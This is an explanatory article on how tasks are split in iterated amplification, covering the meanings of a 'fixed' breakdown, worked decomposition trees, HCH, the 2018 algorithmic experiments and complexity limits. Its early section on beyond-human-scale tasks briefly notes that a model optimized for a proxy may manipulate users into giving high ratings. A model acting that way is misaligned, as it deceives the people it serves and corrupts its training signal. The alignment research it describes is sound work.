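# Fixed and revisable task decomposition in iterated amplification

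## Amplification, and what it means for a breakdown to be fixed

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for any person to answer or check alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the next round takes on harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and tests it on small algorithmic problems. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split reasoning into small pieces, developed many variants of the splitting step.

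The subquestions and the way of combining their answers make up the *decomposition*, or breakdown. In some designs, the worker writes the whole breakdown before anyone answers any part of it. In others, she picks each subquestion after reading the previous answer, and in a few she can revise what she has already written. The word "fixed" can apply to any of these arrangements, and to another that concerns training, so readers learn very little from a claim that amplification uses a fixed breakdown unless they know which one the speaker means.

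### Questions beyond human scale

Training needs a signal that measures how well the model is doing. A program can compute the score in a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a picture. Christiano and colleagues were interested in tasks where neither method works, which they describe as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or running the security of a large computer network. One could judge a new transit system by waiting to see how the city fares, but each data point would take about ten years to arrive. The usual alternative is a quick proxy such as user satisfaction, but a model heavily optimized for a proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

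*Amplification* means letting a person or model answer a question with help from copies of a model, which answer subquestions. In the notation of the 2018 paper, H is the human expert, X is the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) is the composite of H and several copies of X. X learns from the composite as it would otherwise learn from H alone. At the start X answers at random and H does all the useful work, but later H mostly coordinates the copies of X.

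Amplification assumes that a person can split a piece of the task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states. For defending a network, the split might be attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two could interact. One of the smallest parts might be deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The split need not meet an engineer's standards. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of X working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, that is enough to learn from.

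Whoever writes the breakdown also defines what counts as a good answer, because the training has no outside score. When X compares two transit designs, which one counts as better depends only on how H splits the comparison (usefulness, cost, risks) and weighs the answers. That weighing involves value judgments as well as facts.

### A tree for 351 × 5019

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains the mechanics with a multiplication. A worker has a short time, fifteen minutes in Ought's version, and must find 351 × 5019. She sees a *workspace*: the question at the top, a body that fills up with her subquestions and their answers, and a space for her reply. (Other versions add a scratchpad for notes.) By the time she has finished, the tree looks like this:

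```
What is 351 × 5019?                        1,761,669
 ├─ What is 300 × 5019?                    1,505,700
 ├─ What is 50 × 5019?                       250,950
 └─ What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019?    1,761,669
```

Each line is a *node*, which consists of one question, the worker who answers it, and any subquestions that worker asks. Each node has a different worker. The worker who gets 300 × 5019 has the same kind of workspace and can ask subquestions too, but she doesn't know that the original problem is 351 × 5019. The third part of the product, 1 × 5019, has no node because the worker at the top can do it in her head.

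Solving a problem this way, through many small, mostly independent tasks whose workers do not see the whole problem, is called *factored cognition*. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have fifteen minutes to work on a problem and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. With their help, you could do more than you can alone. Now suppose each copy has 100 assistants too, and so on. It is an open question whether enough levels of this could solve every problem that one person could solve by thinking for months, and much of the argument about amplification depends on the answer.

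### Distillation, and the ideal tree

If each node has 100 assistants, the third level below the top has a million workers, so nobody can run many levels, with people or with models. *Distillation* addresses this by training a model to give the amplified system's answers in a single call.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes how amplification and distillation alternate. It sorts tasks into classes T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder than the last. People answer the T₀ tasks and demonstrate how to split a task from any later class into tasks from the class below and combine the results. A model M learns to imitate both. In the amplification step, M solves T₁ tasks by splitting them and answering the T₀ parts. In the distillation step, M is trained on those solutions until it can solve T₁ tasks in one call.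 The next round does the same for T₂. For multiplication, the starting answers would cover single-digit products and multiplying by ten, and a demonstration might be 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7.

This can fail because one cannot, in general, compress an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. Evans and colleagues note that a small neural network will not learn to multiply large integers in one step, even when trained on correct answers. Their more hopeful comparison is AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by distilling a large search into a neural network. The network does not play perfectly, but it plays impressively by human standards.

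Distillation also discards the breakdown. Christiano and colleagues state that the tree only generates training data, one level at a time, and that X may end up solving the task in a quite different, more holistic way. The breakdown therefore shapes the answers X learns from, and through them what X treats as a good answer, but it does not determine how X computes its answers.

If distillation lost nothing and the rounds went on forever, the result would behave like an unlimited tree of people, each of whom can consult people who can consult people. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH"; the acronym contains itself on purpose. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a compact definition. Write Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to the model M. Training keeps pushing M towards Amp(M).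 HCH is the point where the push stops, a model for which

M = Amp(M).

HCH is a fixed point of the operator Amp in the mathematical sense, which is unrelated to whether the task breakdown is fixed. A person inside HCH can still choose her next question based on the last answer. In the idealised version, no time passes for her while the people below her in the tree work.

Hubinger points out that reaching the fixed point would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives chess as an example. An HCH tree could play perfectly by assigning a subtree to every possible move and countermove, but no model trained by iterated amplification could do the same. HCH shows what a way of splitting questions could achieve with unlimited resources.

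### Three meanings of "fixed"

Back to the multiplication, and first to the matter of timing. The worker could not have written her last subquestion at the outset, because it contains 1,505,700 and 250,950, and she did not know those numbers yet. Hers is a *sequential decomposition*, in which she chooses each subquestion after reading the earlier answers. A *one-piece decomposition*, which she would have to write out in full before anyone answered anything, could look like this:

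```
#1   What is 300 × 5019?
#2   What is 50 × 5019?
#3   What is #1 + #2 + 5019?
```

Here #1 and #2 are *placeholders*, names that let a later subquestion refer to an answer that isn't available yet. For this problem the two forms give the same result, because the size of the first answer doesn't affect what to ask second. The results can differ when an answer is unexpected. Suppose the copy that gets 300 × 5019 replies that the numbers are too big for it. The sequential worker can ask for 3 × 5019 instead, and then for a hundred times the result. In the one-piece version, the second question goes ahead as planned, and the third is missing a number it needs.

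Ought's introductory tutorial on programming with language models uses both forms of amplification. The code in *Asking subquestions* has the model list two to five subquestions at once, and the next program in the series answers them all in parallel. Some chapters later, *Amplification Revisited* asks subquestions one at a time, so that later ones can depend on the answers to earlier ones.

*Revision* means changing, dropping or reopening an existing part of the breakdown. A worker may be able to choose her questions one by one without being able to revise. Ought's basic workspace, for example, is append-only, so every question and answer stays where it is. If the worker has the answer to 300 × 5019 and then sees that splitting the other number would have been easier, she can ask for 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19, get 1,755,000 and 6,669, and add them to reach the same 1,761,669. But the abandoned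 question remains in the workspace, and anyone who takes over has to read past it and work out that it no longer matters. In a revisable workspace, which Ought also sketched, she could overwrite it. Conversely, a worker could write all three lines of the one-piece version before seeing an answer, and someone could later replace line #2.

The remaining meaning of "fixed" concerns the *decomposition rule*, the policy that picks the subquestions. In a 2018 talk, Ought defined a context as a snapshot of a workspace, and the human policy as a map from contexts to actions, such as asking a particular subquestion. The policy has no memory, so its action can depend only on what is in the snapshot. "Split the first number into hundreds, tens and units" is a simple rule of this kind. It turns 351 × 5019 into the tree above, and 384 × 19 into 300 × 19, 80 × 19 and 4 × 19. The same rule produces different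 subquestions because the contexts differ.

The rule may change from one training round to the next. Early on, when X can handle only single digits and multiplication by ten, a worker has to split numbers into small parts. Once X can do 351 × 5000 in one call, the old rule still gives right answers but uses more questions than necessary, so the designers might change it to have workers split numbers into larger parts. The simplest version of the method keeps the rule fixed. As *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes it, the models improve every round while the human stays the same. Her questions may still change, because she is reading better answers.

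H can follow one rule for splitting questions throughout training, even while other parts of the system change. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict what H would ask and conclude. They keep updating H′ throughout training because X's answers keep changing, so H′ must predict H's reactions to new kinds of answers. H's rule would change if H left it to X to find useful subquestions, which the paper mentions as a possibility for when X is very sophisticated. When one model learns both to split questions and to answer them, as in the plan from Evans and colleagues, the rule the model actually follows will also drift during training, even if the people who gave the demonstrations never changed how they split questions.

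Ought suggests that a worker should often begin by asking what approach to take, and then ask for the result of carrying out that approach. For 351 × 5019, the first answer might be to split the second number into 5000 and 19. The worker at the top would follow the same very short rule for every problem. The breakdown would be the answer to her first question, and it could change radically if that question got a bigger share of the budget.

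Iterated amplification does not specify whether the breakdown of a task is fixed. Christiano has described it as a very general framework that combines any procedure for making an agent more capable with any procedure for using a strong but slow expert to train a fast agent. The main candidate for the first procedure is to split a task and give the pieces to copies of the agent, and there are many ways to split a task. The 2018 paper likewise lists the construction of Amplify^H(X) as a design decision, alongside the choice of tasks and the way X learns.

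*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* warns that a design no longer approaches HCH in the limit if it drops the arrangement in which a human consults the current model, and that its designers then need some other argument for trusting the result. Within that arrangement, designers can still combine any choices about timing, revision and the rule. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, for example, each subquestion was chosen after the previous answer, the transcript could only grow, and the rule was a hand-written program.

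## Choosing each subquestion after seeing the previous answer

Christiano and colleagues built each node as a loop. H receives a question Q and asks one subquestion, Q₁. The current model X answers it, and H reads that answer, A₁, before choosing Q₂. After k rounds, H gives its own answer, A, to the original question. The loop leaves behind a transcript:

τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Each choice H makes can depend only on what comes before it in this list, so the full set of subquestions doesn't exist until the last round is over. But the number of rounds, k, is fixed by the set-up.

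Asking subquestions in sequence takes longer than asking them all at once, but Christiano and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is an obstacle for a team of people, but a copy of X can start when the previous copy has finished. Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a chapter of the tutorial on language models, sends out the subquestions in parallel for speed. However, one of its exercises lets the model choose whether to answer or ask again, which would remove the fixed k.

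### What H can see

Every question in the 2018 experiments comes with a large *context*, such as a graph or the table of a function. In a real application, the context might be a hundred-page design document. X takes in the whole context, but H never does and instead learns about it by asking *primitive questions*, for example whether a graph has an edge from x to y. These immediately get the correct answer, and all other subquestions go to X.

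All H knows about the problem is the original question and the transcript so far. If H needs information about the graph before it can choose a sensible question, it has to use a round to get that information.

### Permutation powering, worked through

A permutation σ rearranges a set of elements, and σⁿ(x) is the place where x ends up after n applications of σ. X has to learn to compute σⁿ(x) for powers from 2 to 63. H splits each question by halving the power:

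σ²ᵐ(x) = σᵐ(σᵐ(x))

σ²ᵐ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵐ(σᵐ(x)))

Take eight elements, the smallest size in the experiments, and let σ move them round a single loop: 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 3 → 6 → 1. Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H needs two questions about the sixth power and one look-up:

```
What is σ¹³(1)?        5
 ├─ What is σ⁶(1)?     3    (from X)
 ├─ What is σ⁶(3)?     8    (from X)
 └─ What is σ(8)?      5    (primitive)
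```

Walking round the loop confirms the result. Eight steps lead back to 1, and five more pass through 4, 7, 2 and 8 to reach 5. H knew at the start that its second question would be about a sixth power, but it didn't know which element to ask about until X answered 3.

X can answer the sixth-power questions because it learned from easier ones. For σ⁶(1), H would have asked for σ³(1), which is 2, and then for σ³(2), which is 3. H can work out squares and cubes without X, using only look-ups (for σ³(1), these are σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 7 and σ(7) = 2), so X learns them almost at once. H can then use X to reach powers 4 to 7, and after that 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

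Without X, the rule would save no work in computing σ¹³(1). Expanding the tree fully takes exactly thirteen look-ups, the same as following the loop one step at a time, and each further level doubles the work. Christiano and colleagues say that none of their five decompositions is efficient as a plain recursive algorithm. X saves work by giving σ⁶(1) in one call.

When H chooses subquestions in sequence, a mistake in one answer also changes the next question. Suppose X wrongly gives 7 for σ⁶(1). H then asks for σ⁶(7), receives the correct answer 1, looks up σ(1) and reports 4 instead of 5. A permutation never sends two elements to the same place, so an error in the first answer makes the result wrong unless a later error cancels it. If X got 90 per cent of sixth-power questions right, with independent errors, H would get about 81 per cent of questions that depend on two of them right. The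 measured curves have the same general pattern. At each depth, the amplified system is slightly less accurate than X is one level down, and X is less accurate than the amplified system it imitates.

### Which tasks need the earlier answers

The other four tasks depend on sequence to different degrees. The table lists H's questions in order and the number of calls to H that Christiano and colleagues report for each task. The entries for union find and shortest path are simplified.

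| Task | What H asks, in order | What the later questions need | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard search | The sum with the first wildcard set to 0; the sum with it set to 1 | Nothing | 10,000 |
| Permutation powering | σᵐ(x); σᵐ of the result; one look-up if the power is odd | The element just reached | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The definition of x; the values of y and z; f of those values | The names y and z, then their values | 6,000 |
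| Union find | A vertex on the path from x to a labelled vertex; the label for that vertex's component | The vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The first vertex on the path from x to y; the distance from there to y | The vertex | 24,000 |

In wildcard search, the context is a function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits. A question asks for the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each asterisk can be either digit. H replaces the first asterisk with 0 and with 1, asks for the sums over 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\*, and adds them. Both subquestions depend only on the original question, so H could write both before seeing either answer.

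In the sequential assignments task, H is given a list of up to 64 definitions, such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and has to find the value of one variable. H first looks up that variable's definition. If it is a number, H has the answer. If it is f(y, z), H now knows to ask for the values of y and z. H could ask for both at once because neither depends on the other, but it needs both values before it can look up the result in the table of f.

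In union find, the context is a collection of separate trees, each with one labelled vertex, and the question is which label belongs to the tree containing x. H asks for a vertex on the way to the label, then asks the original question about that vertex. In both union find and permutation powering, H could write the second question in advance, with a placeholder for the first answer. This is harder in sequential assignments, because the first answer also determines whether there is anything more to ask. A worker who could not see each answer before choosing the next question would have to prepare questions for every possible answer.

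### Testing an answer in shortest path

In shortest path, H does more with X's answers than copy them into the next question. The context is a directed graph, which at full size has 64 vertices and 128 one-way edges. To find the distance from x to y, H follows these steps:

1. Look up whether there is an edge from x to y. If there is, return 1.
2. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, and call its answer z.
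3. Look up whether there is an edge from x to z. If there is none, return "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, and return that distance plus 1.

H returns the special symbol "?" whenever the answers it has received are inconsistent or inconclusive. A small graph illustrates what this test can detect. Its edges are A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E and D → E, and the question is the distance from A to E. The right answer is 2, through C.

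If X names D as the first vertex, H finds no edge from A to D and returns "?" without asking for the distance from D to E. If X names C, H finds an edge, X gives 1 as the distance from C to E, and H returns 2. If X names B, H also finds an edge, X correctly gives 2 as the distance from B to E, and H returns 3, even though the path through C is shorter. Checking for an edge rules out vertices that cannot be the first step, but it doesn't detect a first step that makes the path longer than necessary.

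The other kind of question in this task asks for the first vertex on the path from x to y, and H answers it in a way that deals with poor directions from X. H first asks X the same question and gets a candidate, z. It then gets a second candidate, w, either by asking X again or by looking up a random neighbour of x, choosing between these at random. If only one candidate is a neighbour of x, H returns that one, and if neither is, it returns a random neighbour of x. If both are, H asks X how far each is from y and returns the closer one. (The published rule has "from z" here, which must be a slip for "from y", because z is one of the candidates.) In the small graph, if z is B and w is C, X gives their distances as 2 and 1 respectively, so H returns C. X then trains on that answer and is more likely to name C the next time.

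A decomposition can include the original question as one of its own subquestions. If people carried this out by hand, each worker would pass the question to another and the process would never end. It works in training because X always returns some answer, and H only has to return a better one on average.

Evans and colleagues present a simpler recursion for the same problem, which they describe as similar to the one in the experiments:

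D(s, t) = minₓ [ D(s, x) + ℓ(x, t) ]

D is the shortest distance, ℓ(x, t) is the length of the edge from x to t, and x ranges over the vertices that have such an edge. H would find all of these vertices, ask for the distance from s to each, add the length of its edge to t, and take the smallest total. Because H has no guess to test, it can ask for all the distances together once it has the list of vertices. How much of a task must be done in sequence therefore depends partly on the rule for splitting it.

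The rule in the experiments stayed the same throughout training, but the questions it produced changed as X's answers improved. Early on, H might look up the edge from A to E, ask X for the first vertex, receive D, look up the edge from A to D and stop with "?". Later, for the same question about the same graph, X would answer C, and H would look up the edge from A to C and go on to ask about the distance from C to E. H still could not request a replacement when a vertex such as D failed the test, because the rule for distances has no step for that.

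### Predicting H while X changes

To save calls to H, as they would have to with a person, Christiano and colleagues run four processes in parallel:

1. Draw a question, answer it with H and X together, and store the transcript.
2. Train the predictor H′ on the stored transcripts, so that it learns to produce each of H's subquestions and the final answer.
3. Draw more questions, answer them with H′ and X together, and keep only the question and the final answer.
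4. Train X on these pairs (Q, A).

Like H, H′ receives the sequence of questions and answers but never the whole context. It can also copy symbols from earlier steps, as permutation powering requires when the answer 3 has to reappear in the next question.

The training data for H′ depends on X. Suppose X picks first vertices at random. A graph in this task has twice as many edges as vertices, so a vertex has two outgoing edges on average. Roughly one guess in four would pass H's adjacency test at the starting size of eight vertices, and roughly one in 32 at 64 vertices. Most early transcripts would then end in "?", and an H′ trained only on those would mostly learn to output "?". The later steps of H's rule become common in the data only once X has improved enough to trigger them, which is the practical reason for updating H′ throughout training.

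This should matter less in other tasks. In permutation powering, H's next step is the same whatever element X names. In sequential assignments, H's rule branches, but only on a primitive answer, which is correct from the beginning. The counts in the table fit this explanation, with 6,000 and 7,000 calls for these two tasks compared with 20,000 and 24,000 for union find and shortest path. They don't establish it, because union find and shortest path also have the most complicated rules, and wildcard search took 10,000 calls although its questions never depend on an answer.

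X has a related problem because it learns from answers that copies of X helped to produce. Christiano and colleagues answered subquestions with an average of X over about a thousand batches rather than with its latest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

The designers also have to make sure that X gets practice on the questions H will ask. For permutation powering, they drew the powers so that each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 came up equally often. Halving a power moves it down one range, so every subquestion is about as common in training as the question it came from. If they had drawn powers evenly from 2 to 63, squares and cubes would have made up only about 3 per cent of the questions, though all the higher powers depend on them. A wrong answer from X doesn't upset this balance, because if it leads H to ask for σ⁶(7) instead of σ⁶(3),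 that is still an ordinary question. But in open-ended tasks, a strange answer could lead H to ask something unlike anything X has practised. Christiano and colleagues say that in a more realistic setting the designer would have to construct a suitable distribution.

### What it cost, and what it was compared with

All five tasks grew from size 8 to size 64 during training. The difficulty rose by one each time X predicted at least 85 per cent of the answers in its dataset. Answers of "?" did not count towards the 85 per cent, because X could predict them easily without mastering the task. Ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers also needed this gradual increase, so it isn't part of amplification itself.

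The experiments compared iterated amplification with supervised learning from correct answers. OpenAI says the tasks had direct algorithmic solutions, which the researchers pretended not to know. The goal was only to match supervised learning while using less information. The method met this goal, as X learned all five tasks with what Christiano and colleagues call at worst a modest slowdown.

Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, H, per task, roughly a thousand times fewer than the tens of millions of correct answers that supervised learning needed. X still trained on at least as many examples, but H′ and X generated them.

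Generating the question-answer pairs for training roughly doubled the computation per question. Producing one answer takes between three and ten calls to both X and H′, and X trains on each pair about ten times before the pair leaves the dataset, so producing a pair takes about as much computation as training on it. The researchers generated the pairs in parallel on a separate machine, so training took no more wall-clock time.

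It is uncertain how much of this carries over to harder questions. H was a hand-written program, and H′ learned to split questions only by copying that short, perfectly consistent program. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions people would produce. They expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, since modelling H might take a high-quality language model. They also expect the saving to persist in some form, because splitting a question is easier than answering it without X's help. That is plausible for tasks that somebody already knows how to split, as was true of every task in the experiments.

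The training also covered a narrow range of decompositions. Evans and colleagues, who in 2019 knew of no other implementation of the method, note that a new model was trained for each task and only split problems into problems of the same kind, so no model had to decide which kind of decomposition suited a question. Every run also used the same loop, so the sequential version of shortest path can't be compared with one in which all the subquestions were written in advance. The experiments show that training can succeed when each subquestion is chosen after seeing the previous answer, but they don't measure how much this helped.

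### What X keeps of the tree

X trains on questions and their answers, never on transcripts. It would receive the question σ¹³(1) and the answer 5 from the worked example, but not the intermediate elements 3 and 8. It may also receive σ⁶(1) as a separate question, but nothing in its training connects the two questions.

X's architecture allows for another method. X encodes the context once and uses that encoding to answer many questions, including subquestions, which made training about ten times faster. For a permutation, X could in principle use the encoding to work out the loops. Thirteen steps around a loop of eight elements end at the same element as five steps, so a model that had recognised the loop could answer σ¹³(1) without halving the exponent. Whether X did something like this is unknown, because Christiano and colleagues report its accuracy but not its method.

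They consider this freedom important to the whole approach. They argue that an interesting problem can often be split into pieces that are solved independently, but that this can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Some earlier neural networks had the recursion built in, so unlike X, they had to work through the pieces every time.

The trained system can still break questions down when it is in use. Evans and colleagues suggest giving it a fast route, which calls the model once, and a slow route, which splits the question and calls the model several times. The system would try the fast route first and take the slow one when confidence in the result was low. The slow route would build a new tree using the current model's answers, so its subquestions could differ from those that the same question produced during training.

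## What a breakdown written in one piece can and cannot express

In the 2018 experiments, H read every answer before asking the next question. If a worker instead has to finish her whole breakdown before seeing any answers, she can submit a plain list of questions, a list with placeholders for earlier answers, or a short program that asks different questions depending on the answers. A plain list may have to be far longer than the sequence of questions she would have asked one at a time. Placeholders restore most of what she loses by not seeing the answers, as long as she can also pass the original question to a fresh copy of herself.

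### Plain lists, placeholders and branches

Ought's tutorial starts with plain lists of subquestions, each of which must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the original question. For "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", the language model wrote five subquestions: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits are and what its side effects are.

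A plain list of subquestions is enough when they all follow from the original question, as in wildcard search. A list worked less well for the question about creatine. Ought's *Answering subquestions* prints the replies, and two of them conflict. One says the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect. The other says without qualification that creatine improves cognitive function in healthy adults and in people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease. A worker who had read the first reply would probably have asked whom the studies tested. The list doesn't include that question, so the model that writes the final answer has to reconcile the two replies on its own.

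With placeholders, the worker could split σ¹³(1) like this:

```
#1   What is σ⁶(1)?
#2   What is σ⁶(#1)?
#3   What is σ(#2)?
```

She doesn't need to know which elements #1 and #2 will turn out to be, because she would ask the same thing about any element. This also limits placeholders, because the wording around #1 can't depend on what #1 turns out to be. Ought uses the same property in a proposal for saving work, where labels such as #1 are *pointers* to data that a worker can pass on without looking at the contents. If the worker chose an action without looking, the system can store it and reuse it for every value the pointer could have.

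Ought illustrates this with the length of a list, an example that also shows where placeholders stop being enough. The length of a list is one more than the length of the same list without its first item. A worker could express that with placeholders alone, but the process would never end, because nothing would tell the next worker to stop at an empty list. The breakdown needs a branch:

```
#1   Is the list empty?
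     If yes, reply 0.
     If no:
         #2   What is the list without its first item?
         #3   What is the length of #2?
         Reply 1 + #3.
```

In the 2018 experiments, H was itself a program with branches, so Christiano and colleagues could have written all five of their breakdowns in one piece, including the test for an edge in shortest path. Their tasks needed questions that depended on earlier answers, but no worker had to be present to read those answers.

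In principle, a program with a branch for every possible answer can do anything a sequential worker can do, but its author has to decide how to react to each answer before seeing any of them. For 351 × 5019, a line such as "if #1 is not a number, ask for 3 × 5019 instead" handles a copy that finds 300 × 5019 too big, if the author thought to include it. But if the copy wrongly replies 1,505,070, the program accepts the answer because it is a number. A worker reading the reply might notice the mistake, since a multiple of 100 has to end in two zeros. The author could have included that test too, but only if she had expected that kind of mistake.

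When the answers are prose, a program can't easily test them. The author can instead add a question for another worker, such as "Does #1 report that the studies disagree?", and branch on yes or no. That brings back human judgment, but only on the point the author chose. If the important thing about #1 is that all the studies came from one laboratory, the worker who notices this has nowhere to report it.

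### How long a plain list has to be

Without placeholders or branches, the worker has to list every question she might want to ask. Suppose she would have asked k yes/no questions in sequence. There is one possible first question, but there are two possible second questions, one for each answer to the first, then four possible third questions, and so on. The full list has

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1

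questions. Two questions in sequence become three on the list, and ten become 1,023. Only ten of those 1,023 answers are ones she would have asked for. If each question has m possible answers instead of two, the sum is

1 + m + m² + … + mᵏ⁻¹ = (mᵏ − 1)/(m − 1)

which comes to more than a billion for ten questions with ten possible answers each.

These formulas give the largest number of questions she could need, and some tasks do need that many. Suppose she has to find a number between 1 and 1,024 and can ask only whether it is greater than some threshold. If she asks one question at a time, she can halve the range with each answer and finish in ten questions. If she writes all the questions in advance, her list has to contain all 1,023 thresholds, because leaving one out would mean she couldn't tell two neighbouring numbers apart. But if she can ask about the number's binary digits, ten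 questions are enough even when she writes them all in advance. The length of the list therefore depends on which questions the copies can answer, as well as on the problem.

Permutation powering falls in between. To find σ²⁶(x) on 64 elements, H asks for σ¹³(x) and then for σ¹³ of the result. That result could be any of the 64 elements, so a plain list has to ask for σ¹³ of every element, which makes 64 questions instead of two. (The formula gives 65 because it counts σ¹³(x) twice. A worker who trusted the answers could leave one question out and infer its answer, since no two elements map to the same element.) An odd power adds a final look-up, so three questions in sequence become 128 in a plain list. The formula allows up to 4,161, but different answers often lead to the same next question. With placeholders, an even power again takes two questions and an odd power three.

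What the worker gets in exchange for a longer list is speed. The amplification program in the tutorial by Ought works in parallel, and one of the exercises is to make it sequential. In outline, the two versions are:

```
Parallel
    write all the subquestions
    answer them at the same time
    answer the original question, using the subanswers

Sequential
    repeat:
        read the answers so far and write the next subquestion
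        answer it
    answer the original question, using the subanswers
```

Suppose a question has five subquestions, and each of those has five more. The parallel program calls the model 37 times: six times to write lists of subquestions and 31 times to answer questions. Because many calls run at the same time, the program takes only as long as five calls in a row. The sequential program writes its subquestions one at a time and makes 61 calls, each of which has to wait for the one before it. If all calls take equally long, the sequential program takes about twelve times as long as the parallel one.

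The parallel program fixes only the questions in advance. The model reads all the subanswers before it writes the reply, so it can decide how much weight to give each one. In the creatine example, it can't add a question about whom the studies tested, but it can still write that the evidence is mixed.

### Handing the question to a fresh copy

With placeholders, a worker can write her whole breakdown in advance and still leave the next decision open. She makes her last subquestion the original question again, together with the answers so far:

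```
What is 351 × 5019?
 ├─ #1   What is 300 × 5019?
 └─ #2   What is 351 × 5019, given that the reply to
         "What is 300 × 5019?" was #1?
```

Whatever comes back as #2 is her answer. The fresh copy that gets this subquestion sees the actual reply in place of #1. If the reply is that the numbers are too big, the copy can adapt:

```
What is 351 × 5019, given that 300 × 5019 was too big?
 ├─ #1   What is 3 × 5019?
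 └─ #2   What is 351 × 5019, given that 300 × 5019 was too big
         and that the reply to "What is 3 × 5019?" was #1?
```

The next copy reads 15,057 and multiplies it by 100 to get 1,505,700. Later copies continue in the same way until one has enough information to reply.

Any sequential decomposition can take this form. Each worker writes the question she would have asked next, adds the hand-over, and stops. Each question still depends on the previous answer, even though every breakdown in the tree is complete before any of its answers arrive. A plain list can't do this, because the hand-over has to include an answer that doesn't exist yet.

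Hand-overs make the tree deeper, however. When one worker asks ten questions in sequence, all ten are one level below her. With hand-overs, the tenth is ten levels below her, and eleven workers do what one did before. If workers on three successive levels would each have asked ten questions, the tree grows from three levels to thirty. A limit on depth therefore also limits how many questions workers can ask in sequence. With the depth setting in Ought's program at 2, workers in a tree built from hand-overs could ask only two questions in a row before a copy had to answer with the information it had.

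Hand-overs also create new kinds of questions. X has to handle σ¹³(1) both on its own and given that σ⁶(1) = 3, so the designers would have to include such half-finished problems in the training questions.

### Waiting for the answers

A hand-over also loses whatever the worker had understood but not written down. This is a practical problem when the workers are people, because subanswers take time to arrive and each worker is supposed to have only fifteen minutes. Ought considers three ways to handle the wait.

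One option is to stop the worker's clock until the answers come in. She keeps everything in her head, but she can also keep thinking while she waits, so she gets more than her fifteen minutes and the task is no longer short.

Another option is to stop the clock and also change workers. One person handles the workspace up to the first subquestion, someone else takes over when the answer arrives, and so on. This loses any understanding that exists only in the first person's head. Ought still prefers this option and considers the loss probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. The notes can hold only so much, because workers have to write and read them within their fifteen minutes.

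The remaining option is for the worker to finish by writing a simple program that will combine the answers. According to Ought, this restricts H to computations that are "tail-recursive with respect to human computation". In programming, a procedure is tail-recursive if calling itself is the last thing it does, so it has nothing left to do when the result comes back. Similarly, all the human thinking at the worker's node happens before the answers arrive.

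How much this matters depends on what the program can do. Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. If the program can only do arithmetic, the worker has to choose the weights for cost and risk before she knows whether the risk is a late delivery or a collapsing tunnel. If its last step can pass the results to another worker, that worker can weigh cost and risk after seeing the answers. This has much the same effect as changing workers while the answers are pending.

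A hand-over loses nothing if the worker has no memory beyond the workspace, as with the predictor H′, because a fresh copy given the same record does exactly what the old one would have done. It does lose something when the worker is a person, or any model that carries reasoning from one question to the next without recording it in the workspace.

### What depth makes possible

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use complexity theory to ask which problems a tree of this kind could solve in principle. They replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. They mainly study debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, but they expect amplification to have similar power. Both methods match a definition of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with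 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Amplification matches the definition based on recursion to polynomial depth.

In their description of amplification, one module turns a question into subquestions and another combines the answers, as with a plain list. They remark that the second subquestion could depend on the first answer, but that this makes no difference to their argument. *Quantified Boolean formulas* show why. An example is ∃x ∀y (x or y), which states that there is a value of x for which "x or y" is true whatever y is. Each variable can be only 0 or 1, so a worker can remove the first one by asking about both cases:

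```
∃x ∀y (x or y)              true
 ├─ ∀y (0 or y)             false
 │   ├─ 0 or 0              false
 │   └─ 0 or 1              true
 └─ ∀y (1 or y)             true
     ├─ 1 or 0              true
     └─ 1 or 1              true
```

For ∃ ("there is"), she replies "true" if at least one of the two answers is true, and for ∀ ("for every"), only if both are. She knows the two subquestions before she sees any answer, as in wildcard search. A formula with n variables gives a tree n levels deep. Every problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into a formula of this kind, so a tree of polynomial depth can solve any of them with plain lists of two questions.

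Choosing each question after seeing the previous answer doesn't take such a tree beyond PSPACE either. A computer could work through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the transcripts between the top and its current position. These fit in polynomial memory whether the questions were chosen one by one or all at once.

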